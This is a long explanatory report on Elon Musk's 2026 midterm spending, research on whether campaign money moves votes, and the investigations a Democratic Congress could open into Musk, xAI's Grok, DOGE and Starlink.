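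"Traceable" presumably means money that public filings connect to a particular race. *WIRED* had been running a live tracker of America PAC's spending since early October, based on the committee's FEC reports of payments for advertisements, mailers and texts, according to Political Wire's *Tracker Reveals Elon Musk's Midterm Spending* (2026). The campaign group Guardrails Action built a similar tracker, *Musk Money Watch*, which uses America PAC's 24-hour and 48-hour notices of independent expenditures. These notices name the race and the candidate, and the tracker shows the running total the committee reported for each race. But America PAC's filings leave out Musk's biggest expense, the $158 million that reached Texas through the Senate Leadership Fund, and it is not clear whether *WIRED* included that money in its final figure.

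The 99% figure limits how much could have gone to winners. Even if Musk had put $400 million, the amount in *WIRED*'s headline, into races that were already decided, winners would have benefited from less than $4 million. *WIRED* must therefore have either counted the $10 million for Morris in Kentucky as money spent on a loser or left it out. If it had counted Morris as a winner, the share going to losers could have exceeded 99% only if the total was more than $1 billion.

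The biggest omission from a count like this is pooled money. At least $57 million of the $474 million Musk had given by mid-October went to groups that spread their spending over many races, or to Trump's super PAC. This includes the $30 million for House races and the $10 million for the Republican Governors Association. Some of it surely helped candidates who won. General turnout work is also hard to assign to one race, since a canvasser who persuades a Texas Republican to vote may help everyone on the party's ticket. *WIRED* also counted only races decided by the next morning, so it probably left out Alaska. Including that race would have slightly raised the share spent on losers.

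The BBC's count is harder to interpret because Porter does not explain what qualified a candidate as "backed". It probably covers more than America PAC's spending, since the committee had worked in 43 congressional races by the end of October and would normally support one candidate in each, far short of 106. The rest may include candidates who received direct donations, ran in state races or were endorsed by Musk on X. A candidate who was "not defeated" was not necessarily elected, and could have withdrawn, as Morris did, or still have been waiting for a result.

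If most of the 62 did win, they did so with little traceable spending from Musk. His total of less than $4 million averages less than $65,000 each, though the BBC and *WIRED* may not have covered the same candidates. By comparison, America PAC spent $247,000 supporting Paxton in the second half of August alone.

The BBC's count also gives a House candidate in a safe district the same weight as Paxton, so a donor can score higher by supporting incumbents who are almost certain to win than by concentrating on close races. Judging whether Musk's candidates did well would require a breakdown by how competitive each race was, even though 58% looks respectable next to the share of House seats Republicans won nationally, about 40%.

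Most headlines judged Musk's results against the money he spent. PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026) said he had the "worst return on investment" of the elections, and Cameron called his efforts one of the most conspicuous losses "on a per-dollar basis". Those descriptions fit the results. Dina's *Midterms* (2026) went further, saying his candidates had lost "almost everywhere". That is true of the races where he is known to have spent millions but, if the BBC's figures are right, not of his candidates as a whole.

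## Whether the spending helped, failed or backfired

Nobody knows how Musk's most expensive candidates would have done without his money, so their defeat does not show that it did nothing for them. Without it, Paxton might have lost by more, or by less if Musk's involvement put off more voters than the advertising won over. *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’* (Sataua, 2026) quotes an interview Musk gave on 18 November at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, a business conference. He said he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much for so little, but "maybe it would have been much worse without that".

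Commentators were more certain. Reason's *Elon Musk is right that money can't buy elections* (2026) took its headline from another remark Musk made that day. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* thought the spending "may even have hurt Republicans", as quoted in Political Wire's *$500 Million Bought Elon Nothing* (2026). Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* that it "backfired spectacularly".

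### Why win rates mislead

Donors and parties send money where they think a seat is in danger, so heavy spending and defeat often go together even when the spending helps. In the 1970s, the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that members of Congress who spent more on re-election tended to do worse. They were spending more because they faced strong challengers.

Texas fits the pattern. Musk's team approached other Republicans in late August because both feared losing the state's Senate seat within weeks, according to an Axios story excerpted in Political Wire's *Inside Elon Musk’s Massive Texas Rescue Mission* (2026). Axios' *GOP's Senate map gets shakier as Texas, Iowa become toss-ups* (2026) reported that the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, had moved the race from "lean Republican" to "toss-up" a few days earlier. Musk's first $75 million arrived almost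 three weeks after the rating change.

The same caution applies to his record in the House. Semblen's *Musk's Midterm Spending and Democratic Election Wins*, a comparison of news coverage, cites a Reuters count of 37 House Republicans whom Musk had backed. Three had won, 33 had lost, and one race was uncalled. That is far worse than the BBC's broader count, and worse than the ten wins out of 18 in 2024. But if his committee picked the most endangered Republicans in a year when the whole party was losing, most of them would have lost with or without him. The count does rule out a large effect, because money that could reliably add five points in a close House race should have saved more than three of them.

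Candidates who pay for their own campaigns have a poor record too. Brookings' *Are the very rich taking over American politics* found that only 33 of the 183 candidates who put more than $1 million of their own money into a campaign between 2018 and 2024 won, or 18%. Many were long shots whom other donors had declined to support, so the low win rate mostly reflects the kind of candidate who self-funds.

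In a 1994 study of House elections, the economist Steven Levitt looked only at contests in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once, so that their personal strengths and weaknesses largely cancelled out. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars was associated with a change of at most about a third of a percentage point in the vote. Simple comparisons between high and low spenders had suggested much bigger effects for challengers.

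### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random who gets a visit, a leaflet or an advertisement. Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran the best-known one in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 midterms, with about 30,000 registered voters. A visit from a canvasser raised turnout by eight or nine percentage points among people who answered the door. Each piece of mail raised it by about half a point, and phone calls had no measurable effect. Canvassing had smaller effects in most later trials.

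These results favour the turnout work that Musk's America PAC was revived to do, but the effect of such work is limited in a state as large as Texas. If the PAC's canvassers had spoken to a million Texas Republicans who were unsure whether to vote, even an effect as large as New Haven's would have produced fewer than 90,000 extra votes, less than one percentage point in a race with around 10 million voters.

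Changing people's minds is harder. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls and mail, including nine of their own. Their best estimate was that, on average, such contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Early contact sometimes moved opinion, but the change had faded by election day. They found exceptions, mainly where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to identify voters who might switch. The attacks on Talarico over gender and the border were meant to portray him as such a candidate.

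Most of the $158 million that Musk routed to Texas went on advertising, mainly television, for which the evidence is more favourable. One of the few large experiments on such advertising took place in Texas. In early 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists choose at random when and how heavily about $2 million of television and radio advertising ran in different parts of the state, while a polling firm interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. A heavy week of television raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of the gain had vanished a week or two later.

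John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw tested whether such effects last until people vote. Using election results from 2000 to 2018, they compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where similar voters see different amounts of political advertising. They found that advertising changed results, more by persuading voters than by affecting turnout. The effect was much larger in races for senator, governor and lower offices than for president, probably because voters know less about those candidates.

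In that research, the effect of advertising depends on how much more one side advertises than the other. Groups backing Paxton paid for just under half of the advertising in Texas, so the two sides were roughly level. Without Texas PAC's share, Paxton's side would have had about $80 million, perhaps a third of what Talarico's side had. Musk's money therefore probably helped Paxton more than it would have helped a candidate who already matched his opponent's advertising, but it only brought Paxton level with Talarico. By October, voters had also seen so many advertisements that another was unlikely to tell them anything new.

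Even $80 million may be the wrong baseline. If Musk had stayed out, the Senate Leadership Fund might have taken money from other Senate races to save the Texas seat, so part of the effect of his gifts may have been in other states. Republicans still lost eight other Senate seats, so any benefit there would have been narrower defeats or seats they held.

### How many votes the Texas money could have moved

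Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, makes a simple estimate by assuming that $1,000 of campaign spending changes one voter's mind. He calls this assumption "very conservative" in Platypus Economics' *Elections are cheap when you're a trillionaire*, meaning that he thinks the true cost is lower. On that assumption, the Texas money moved the race by about four points, against a losing margin of 12, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk cost GOP their Senate majority with one 'dumb' money move* (2026).

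At $1,000 a voter, the $212 million behind Paxton would have persuaded 212,000 people to switch candidates. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would have moved by 424,000 votes, about 4% of the roughly 10 million votes that Wolfers's figures imply.

The result would already include those four points, so on Wolfers's assumption Paxton would have lost by about 16 points without Musk. To win, he would have needed about 600,000 more people to switch, which would have cost another $600 million even if every extra dollar had worked as well as the first and Democrats had not responded.

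The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed price of a vote.

| Cost of changing one vote | Votes changed by $212 million | Effect on the margin | Paxton's loss without the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 848,000 | 17 points | 29 points |
| $500 | 424,000 | 8 points | 20 points |
| $1,000 | 212,000 | 4 points | 16 points |
| $2,000 | 106,000 | 2 points | 14 points |
| $5,000 | 42,000 | 1 point | 13 points |

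The first row is hard to believe because it would mean that a race rated a toss-up in August was heading for a 29-point Democratic win in a state Trump had carried by nearly 14. The $500 row is doubtful for the same reason. Changing a vote in Texas probably cost Musk $1,000 or more, and the money probably moved the margin by four points at most. The effect was smaller if much of the money was spent on turnout, because a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home adds only one vote to the margin, whereas a switcher adds two.

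Wolfers has used the same $1,000 figure to argue that Musk "bought" the 2024 presidential election. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by about 230,000 votes combined, so 115,000 people voting the other way would have changed the outcome. At $1,000 each, that comes to $115 million, or $230 million allowing for money spent in other swing states that turned out not to matter. Musk spent more than either sum, so his money could have been decisive if the $1,000 figure is right, but the argument depends entirely on that figure. The argument also has to account for all three states moving towards Trump by less than the country did between 2020 and 2024. Kamala Harris's campaign was also spending heavily there, which may have cancelled out whatever Musk achieved.

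Under the same assumption, Wolfers estimates that Republicans would have kept all six 2026 Senate seats in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi and South Carolina if about 124,000 people had changed their votes, at a cost of roughly $130 million. The Senate would then have split 50 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking ties. In its headline, Raw Story blamed Musk for his party losing the majority. Wolfers was more careful and called the scenario "a little bit contrived", since it needs a donor who knows in advance where the close races will be. In August, party operatives still considered Kansas and Mississippi long shots for Democrats, according to Axios' *Dems turning more GOP Senate strongholds into midterm battlegrounds* (2026). A donor choosing between those states and Texas in early September would have had good reason to choose Texas.

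### Texas and similar states

Results in Republican states where Musk spent little give another estimate of what would have happened without him. Cook moved Iowa to "toss-up" on the same day as Texas. Trump's 2024 lead in Alaska was 13.3 points according to Elections Daily, close to the 13.9 that the University of Houston gives for Texas. The table compares Trump's 2024 leads with the 2026 Senate results. Wolfers counts the last five states listed as close races, so the true swings there are probably not much above the minimums shown.

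| State | Trump's lead in 2024 | Democratic lead in the 2026 Senate race | Swing to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | about 14 points | 12 points | about 26 points |
| Iowa | about 13 points | small | at least 13 points |
| Alaska | about 13 points | small | at least 13 points |
| Kansas | about 16 points | small | at least 16 points |
| South Carolina | about 18 points | small | at least 18 points |
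| Mississippi | about 23 points | small | at least 23 points |

Texas swung much further than Iowa or Alaska, which had almost the same starting point. That counts against the idea that Musk's money greatly narrowed the loss. If the money narrowed it by four points, Texas would have been heading for a swing of about 30 points without it.

It is weaker evidence that Musk made things worse. Paxton's scandals and Talarico's fund-raising could also explain the gap, and Alaska's Republican, unlike Paxton, was a sitting senator. Mississippi also had a very large swing, without half a billion dollars from Musk. Paxton was not the only Texas Republican to do badly, either. Greg Abbott lost the governor's race, which Cook still rated "likely Republican" in August, although Musk had supplied only about a twentieth of his funds.

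Voters' dissatisfaction with Trump is a simpler explanation, and it covers all six states. In an October AP-NORC poll, a strong majority of voters thought Trump was falling short at home and abroad and wanted major change (PBS News, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change, AP-NORC poll finds*, 2026). In a September survey by NPR, PBS News and Marist, most voters wanted Democrats to win, and Trump's unpopularity was an outsize reason (Fowler, *Poll*, 2026). According to *Rolling Stone*, Republicans also went into the last weekend behind in polling, candidate quality and voter mobilisation, and ahead only in money (quoted in Political Wire, *Musk’s Dark Money May Not Be Enough to Swing Texas*, 2026).

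### Whether Musk drove voters away

Musk's spending could have hurt Republicans by repelling voters directly or by giving Democrats an issue with which to raise money and turn out their own supporters. Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor at Stetson University, told Cameron that some voters dislike seeing a billionaire try to buy an election. Noah (2026), in *The Midterms Are a Referendum on Elon Musk*, called Musk a "ripe target" and urged Democrats to use him as an issue. Noah pointed out that eight of the ten largest individual donors had given to Republicans, and that those eight accounted for more than $1 billion of the ten donors' $1.2 billion.

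More than half a dozen Republican strategists in the Texas race told NBC News that they hoped Musk would keep his distance, because Democrats would turn him into a "boogeyman" if he became more visible (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Flying Under the Radar in Texas Races*). They wanted him to repeat what he did in 2024, when he spent heavily and the party won, so they feared his presence rather than his money. By late September he had announced no events in Texas.

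Musk campaigned in Wisconsin for Brad Schimel in April 2025 and handed out $1 million cheques to voters. Estimates of his spending range from about $20 million, according to KQED, to $25 million in The Week's *Offseason elections spell danger for the GOP*. Schimel lost by ten points, five months after Trump had won the state by one. The next day, the Democrats' main House super PAC invited Musk, whom it called "one of the most unpopular men in America", to campaign with Republicans everywhere, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Democrats Urge Musk to Campaign with GOP Candidates*.

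Wisconsin's result shows Musk's effect less clearly than it seems to, because the state had held an almost identical election without him two years before. The Hill's *Whole Hog Politics* compares the two. In 2023, when control of the court was also at stake, the liberal candidate won by 11 points. In 2025, with Musk involved, the conservative lost by ten, on a much higher turnout. If he both drew out Republicans and provoked Democrats, the two effects came close to cancelling out. Two Florida districts that voted on the same day also make it harder to attribute the Wisconsin loss to Musk. He played little part in those races, but the Republican margin fell from more than 30 points the previous November to about 14, a bigger drop than Wisconsin's.

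Musk's entry into the Wisconsin race clearly attracted money to the other side. Democratic billionaires, including Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, responded with large gifts, and total spending passed $100 million. There is less evidence of this in Texas. Talarico's big fund-raising quarter ended in September, before the public knew who was paying for Paxton's advertisements. Donors could have been reacting to news that Musk was reviving America PAC, but not to the size of his Texas gifts.

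The timing of the final swing fits a backlash somewhat better. *Texas Senate race nears Election Day with much at stake* (Guo and Birenbaum, 2026) described the candidates as neck and neck on 31 October, and Talarico won by 12 points three days later. From mid-October until the vote, he told audiences that Musk was trying to buy the seat. But Democrats also won Kansas and Mississippi, which few people had expected, so the surprise in Texas may have been part of a national one that polls missed.

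Polls on Musk himself do not establish whether his spending on Paxton helped or backfired. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans had an unfavourable view of him and 42% a favourable one, and Marquette University's law school found almost the same in Wisconsin. Both polls predate the Texas campaign by well over a year, and many of the people who disliked him would have voted Democratic anyway. A better test would be a survey experiment in which researchers told a random half of a sample of Texans how much Musk had spent on Paxton, then compared the two halves' voting intentions.

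Some backlash in Texas is plausible, and it may have cancelled out whatever the advertising gained. But it would have decided the race only if it moved the margin against Paxton by over 12 points more than Musk's money moved it in his favor. Nothing in Wisconsin or in the research on campaigns suggests an effect that large.

### What Musk says now, and 2028

Musk told the DealBook audience that he had wanted to keep a Republican Senate majority of 51 seats and had failed. He said that American elections were "not just about money" and that he would have spent less if he could "rewind the clock", but he did not say that he would stop spending. *Elon Musk Regrets Spending Nearly $500 Million Backing Republicans* (Katz, 2026) reported the same regret.

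He also distanced himself from Trump's movement, Make America Great Again. "I'm not MAGA," he said, two years after telling a rally that he was "dark gothic MAGA". He added that he was not sure what the word meant, but that it did not describe him if it meant "blind adherence" to Republican policies. The Jerusalem Post's *Elon Musk distances himself from MAGA, calls $500m. midterm spend 'foolish'* quotes him as saying that both parties had positives and negatives and that he was "ideologically quite moderate". He also called Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, "quite moderate". He had just spent money trying to defeat her, but he has an obvious business reason to be polite to her.

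Trump told NBC News that Musk was "a friend of mine" but warned that people who veer away from MAGA "don't do very well", according to Semblen. The two men have fallen out and reconciled before, so neither remark is a good guide to 2028.

Musk's regret is not a good guide either. He said in May 2025 that he had "done enough" and then gave more than he ever had. Wolfers thinks Musk has every reason to do so again. Wolfers (2026) argues in *Why Didn't Elon Musk Spend More?* that federal decisions on contracts, tariffs and safety rules matter so much to Musk's companies that $474 million was small beside what he had at stake. A week later, in *Money in Politics Is a Plumbing Problem*, Wolfers (2026) described Musk as "batting one for two", counting 2024 as a probable success. A donor who sees his record that way would sooner blame the choice of Paxton, or the year, than the method.

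Money can also buy influence over a party that loses. Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Rogelberg that researchers have come to see money's main effect as "setting the agenda", meaning deciding which issues a party talks about and pursues. By that measure, he said, Musk "basically gets to steer a political party", and his gifts may matter more for the 2028 Republican presidential contest than they did in November. Candidates will need money, and few other donors could finance a national campaign alone.

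Keena's argument is stronger on access than on policy. Musk was Trump's biggest donor in 2024, yet a few months later he could not stop a tax and spending bill he hated. He spent most of his 2026 money on general attacks on Democrats, and so far there is little sign that it changed Republican positions. Threatening to fund primary challengers may give him more power, because primaries are smaller and cheaper and the voters are all Republicans. But Nate Morris, his one big primary investment of the cycle, did not become the nominee. Candidates who take Musk's money in 2028 can also expect the attacks that Paxton faced.

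The first evidence of Musk's intentions will come by the end of January, when America PAC must report to the FEC on its finances through 31 December. The report will show whether he is keeping the committee going, as he did after 2024.

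## Investigations a Democratic Congress can open

Democrats in Congress were sending questions to Musk and xAI long before the midterms, but neither had to answer. From 3 January 2027 Democrats can issue subpoenas, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, a running list of planned inquiries. The election raised few new complaints about xAI, but Democrats can use subpoenas to pursue the old ones. Enforcing those subpoenas depends partly on the Justice Department, which answers to Trump.

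### How Congress gets documents and testimony

An inquiry usually starts with a letter, which any member of Congress can write and the recipient can ignore. In August, House Democrats wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify about recent security incidents, but had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

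A preservation letter asks someone to keep documents that Congress may want later, but doesn't force anyone to hand them over. Destroying documents to keep them from Congress can be a crime even before a subpoena arrives, and a company that has received a preservation letter will struggle to argue that its deletions were routine.

A subpoena is the first step that legally binds the recipient. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while some Senate committees require a committee vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member. The subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, meaning it concerns something Congress could pass a law about. Lawyers for both sides then typically spend weeks negotiating what the company will hand over. Courts rarely block a congressional subpoena in advance, so a company that objects usually has to refuse and wait for the committee to respond.

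Witnesses often answer questions in private before any public hearing. They may agree to an interview, or the committee may compel them to testify under oath in a deposition. The Fifth Amendment would let Musk decline to answer questions if the answers might incriminate him, but its protection against self-incrimination doesn't extend to companies such as SpaceX and xAI.

If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to hold the witness in contempt, and the full House or Senate then votes on whether to refer the case for prosecution. Criminal contempt of Congress carries one to twelve months in jail. The case goes to the US attorney in Washington, who is part of the Justice Department, and the department has long maintained that it can decline to prosecute. Under President Biden, it prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two Trump advisers who had defied the House inquiry into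 the Capitol riot, and each served four months in prison. It declined to charge two others, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino. Trump's Justice Department would be very unlikely to prosecute the president's largest donor unless Trump and Musk fell out again.

Prosecutors have five years to bring a contempt charge, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still charge Musk over a refusal in 2027. A pardon would prevent that. Trump has promised Musk one in advance, according to Demand Progress' petition *Subpoena Elon Musk and hold him accountable for DOGE!*, which cites a Common Dreams story from the day before the election. A president can pardon people before they are charged, but not before they commit the offence. Trump would therefore have to pardon Musk after the refusal, even if he had already pardoned him before it.

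A pardon would not cancel the subpoena. It could make Musk's testimony easier to get, because he could no longer refuse to answer by citing the risk of prosecution for the federal crimes the pardon covered.

Congress can avoid the Justice Department by suing. If the judge agrees with the committee, the court orders the witness to comply and can fine or jail a witness who disobeys. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, in an inquiry into sex trafficking. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue, and it won a court order ten months after the subpoena. The Senate would find it harder to sue Musk, because Republicans could filibuster the resolution authorising the suit and Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. The House can authorise a suit by simple majority, but its subpoenas expire when the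 Congress that issued them ends in January 2029.

The White House can resist a congressional investigation much more easily than a private company can. A president can claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice, and the court fight can outlast the inquiry. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. The statute that lets the Senate sue private parties excludes most suits against federal officials over their official work.

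xAI has no executive privilege of its own, but the government could intervene to stop it from cooperating. In 1976 the Justice Department sued AT&T to keep the company from giving a House subcommittee documents about wiretaps, and the two branches eventually negotiated a compromise. Trump could try something similar with records of his conversations with Grok or with SpaceX's military contracts. He could also claim privilege over advice that Musk gave while running DOGE, since Musk was then a government employee.

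A company may find it easier to comply with a subpoena than to fight it. SpaceX missed a New York City Council hearing on AI safety but sent someone to testify after the council subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026).

### The likely chairs

The senior Democrat on a committee normally becomes its chair when the party wins a majority. In the House, that puts Jamie Raskin of Maryland in line to chair the Judiciary Committee and Robert Garcia of California in line to chair the Oversight Committee, which can investigate almost anything the government does. Jim Himes of Connecticut is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, which oversees technology companies among other industries.

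In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut leads the Democrats on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that took Backpage to court. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire leads the Democrats on Foreign Relations but did not run for re-election. The next most senior Democrat on that committee is Chris Coons of Delaware. NPR reported that Coons has already written on X about questions he will ask Musk "when I subpoena him".

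Democratic investigators will have to divide their time between Musk and other targets. In November Garcia wrote to 12 people close to Trump ahead of inquiries into the administration and the Trump family's businesses, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026). The newest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's list, from late November, concern the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company.

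xAI is also not the main target of Congress's interest in AI safety. Casar, the Democrat behind the August letters, led 29 members in sending OpenAI 23 questions about a security incident. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What lawmakers have asked for so far

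The table lists the main inquiries that could extend to xAI. "Requested" means lawmakers have asked for records or answers without the power to compel them, and "announced" means they have promised to act in the new Congress. Only Blumenthal's DOGE inquiry has formally begun, and he opened it while in the minority.

| Subject | Who is asking | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE and Musk's conflicts of interest | Blumenthal | February 2025 | Begun |
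| Safety testing of Grok | A congressional task force on antisemitism | July 2025 | Requested |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | House Energy and Commerce Democrats | February 2026 | Requested |
| xAI's reports of child exploitation | Chuck Grassley, Republican chair of Senate Judiciary | April 2026 | Requested |
| Federal money for Musk's companies | House members from Silicon Valley | October 2026 | Announced |
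| Trump's conversations with Grok | Raskin and Garcia | October 2026 | Requested |
| Musk's testimony on DOGE | House Democrats, including Garcia | November 2026 | Announced |
| Starlink and Starshield records | Shaheen and Coons | November 2026 | Requested |
| Briefing on Starshield | Himes | November 2026 | Requested |

Most of these predate the election. The Starshield letters of November came after it but concern disruptions that began in October.

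### Trump's conversations with Grok

Raskin and Garcia addressed their letter about Grok to Trump, not to xAI. The letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), is dated 28 October, six days before the vote. It followed a report in *TIME* that Musk had met Trump in the Oval Office in December 2025 and that Trump had asked Grok questions there. An official who was present told the magazine that the questioning went on for hours and covered Trump's presidency and legacy, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026).

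Trump asked Grok, among other things, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a "deeply unpopular dictator" and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured him. The United States had been building up its forces in the Caribbean since the previous summer, so the timing does not show that Grok influenced the decision.

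The letter is based on the Presidential Records Act, which makes the records of a president's official work the property of the United States. The Act covers documents that the president, his immediate staff or his advisers in the Executive Office create or receive while doing that work. Raskin and Garcia argue that these documents include prompts typed into chatbots such as Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, and the chatbots' answers.

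They were concerned, first, that Trump had consulted an error-prone technology about a military operation without consulting Congress. They cited a CNN report that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Second, they warned that using commercial chatbots could expose secrets, and noted that Grok's owner has business interests in China, an ally of Maduro. Third, they argued that a chatbot's designers could shape its advice, and cited Musk's changes to Grok in 2025, after which it praised Hitler. They offered no evidence that anyone had adjusted Grok's answer about Venezuela.

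In the letter, Raskin and Garcia asked only that Trump preserve the records and that his staff give them a closed-door briefing by 11 November. The briefing was to cover Trump's use of chatbots and White House rules on storing, securing and monitoring chatbot conversations, according to a press release from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). Because the briefing was to be private, the White House could have given it without the public learning of it.

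The Presidential Records Act is a weak tool for getting these records soon. It has no penalty for a president who fails to keep them, courts have been reluctant to supervise how a sitting president complies, and the public normally can't request them until at least five years after the president leaves office.

xAI may be an easier source. If Trump used Grok through Musk's account, the company's servers may still hold the conversation, and the White House may never have had a copy. A committee could subpoena xAI for it in January. xAI could object that a 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what some technology companies may disclose about their users' messages and makes no exception for congressional subpoenas. Whether that law covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. It does allow disclosure with the user's consent, so if the account was Musk's, he could probably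 remove that obstacle himself. Trump could still claim executive privilege.

### Grok's safety records

Basu (2026) reported on 9 November in *Elon Musk's empire braces for Democratic crackdown* that lawmakers had "already demanded SpaceX's AI safety records". The article did not name the lawmakers, list the records or give SpaceX's answer. The quoted phrase could refer to a new letter or to one of several that xAI had received in the previous 16 months.

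In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts on X, a congressional task force sent a letter asking how xAI kept such material out of Grok's training data and what safety testing the company completed before it released an update (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). The task force asked for written answers by 11 August. xAI apologised publicly in July and blamed a faulty software update that had been live for 16 hours, but it said little about how it normally tested Grok.

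In February 2026, the senior Democrats on Energy and Commerce asked Musk when he had learned that Grok was producing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, what safeguards he had put in place, and whether xAI had removed any images at the request of law enforcement, according to MLex's *US Democrats question Musk on response to non-consensual deepfakes* (2026). Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites an estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. An image can be sexualised without showing nudity, so the two statements don't strictly conflict, but a committee with a subpoena could check what people inside xAI knew and when.

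Republicans have also asked xAI for records. Grassley asked what the company had done in 2026 to improve its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, including the location information that helps police find victims. Unlike the Democrats, he wrote as a committee chair, so his committee could already have followed up with a subpoena.

A group of Democrats also wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February about his decision to run Grok on the department's networks, citing Grok's record of Holocaust denial and deepfakes (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The next month, Elizabeth Warren sent him questions about Grok in classified systems (Office of Senator Warren). The Pentagon's own assessments of Grok could be useful evidence, but Congress would have to get them from an agency under Trump's control.

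xAI has more to fear from a subpoena for its own test results and internal messages. It could ask a committee to keep trade secrets confidential, and committees often agree, but they don't have to. Anything a committee published could also help people who are suing the company. Pallone (2026) has shown how wide such an inquiry could be. In July he wrote to Musk about gas turbines that xAI was running without permits to power its Colossus 2 site, and he treated xAI, SpaceX and their subsidiaries as a single company.

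### DOGE and government data

Blumenthal started asking about DOGE within weeks of its creation. On 5 February 2025 he wrote to six of Musk's companies (Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, Neuralink and The Boring Company) and told them to preserve records related to Musk's government work. In the letter to SpaceX, Blumenthal (2025) also asked what the company had done about Musk's conflicts of interest during that work.

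The companies replied, but the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Hits Back at Musk Companies* accused them of failing to answer basic questions. On 25 February Blumenthal (2025) gave xAI until 4 March to confirm that it would keep the records. In April he turned to whether DOGE had affected investigations of Musk's businesses. Blumenthal (2025) asked The Boring Company to list every federal investigation, lawsuit or regulatory proceeding active against it when Trump took office, and to say what had since happened to each.

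A committee could investigate whether xAI gained anything from DOGE's access to government data. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse such data, but could not determine which data they had put into it. If they used personal or confidential records, a committee would want to know whether xAI kept copies or used them to train Grok. No public evidence shows that it did, but a committee could find out from xAI's logs and records of who had access to which databases.

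House Democrats have said they will pursue Musk himself. James Walkinshaw of Virginia wrote on X that Musk "must answer for it under oath", NPR reported. Garcia has said he will lead investigations into Musk, according to Demand Progress. The group wants Congress to subpoena Musk, and *Investigating Elon* (Moynihan, 2026) also argues for a subpoena. Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks someone who used so much public power should have to account for it.

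Musk personally bears the legal risk here. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told NPR that Musk would have committed a crime if he had worked on anything he knew would affect SpaceX. Prosecutors would have five years to charge him, a limit that would expire between early and mid-2030, more than a year after Trump's term ends. Trump's promised pardon would matter more here than in a contempt case because the conduct has already happened.

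Musk did not respond to NPR's questions, but he has played down how much he depends on Washington. He wrote on X on 6 November that government contracts would make up less than 5% of SpaceX's revenue within a year and that he was "happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want", according to Basu. His statement may reassure investors, but it doesn't address whether he used his government job to help his companies.

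### Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine

Starshield is a military-grade version of Starlink that the US government buys and Ukraine uses at the front. Shaheen and Coons wrote in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) that both services were restricted in Ukraine from 13 to 24 October 2026, disrupting the drones Ukrainian forces use to shoot down Russian missiles and drones. On 12 November, Ukraine reported new disruptions to Starshield along the whole front line.

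Accounts conflict over who was responsible. Musk attributed the limits on Starshield to the US military and ultimately to Trump. Hegseth later suggested that SpaceX could impose them under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that decisions on Starlink access were up to the company. A group of House members from Silicon Valley wrote to the White House on 23 October that, according to later reporting, Musk had personally authorised the restrictions. But their letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) cited a Defense News story whose headline traced the order to the White House. Both accounts could be true if Musk approved restrictions that the White House had requested.

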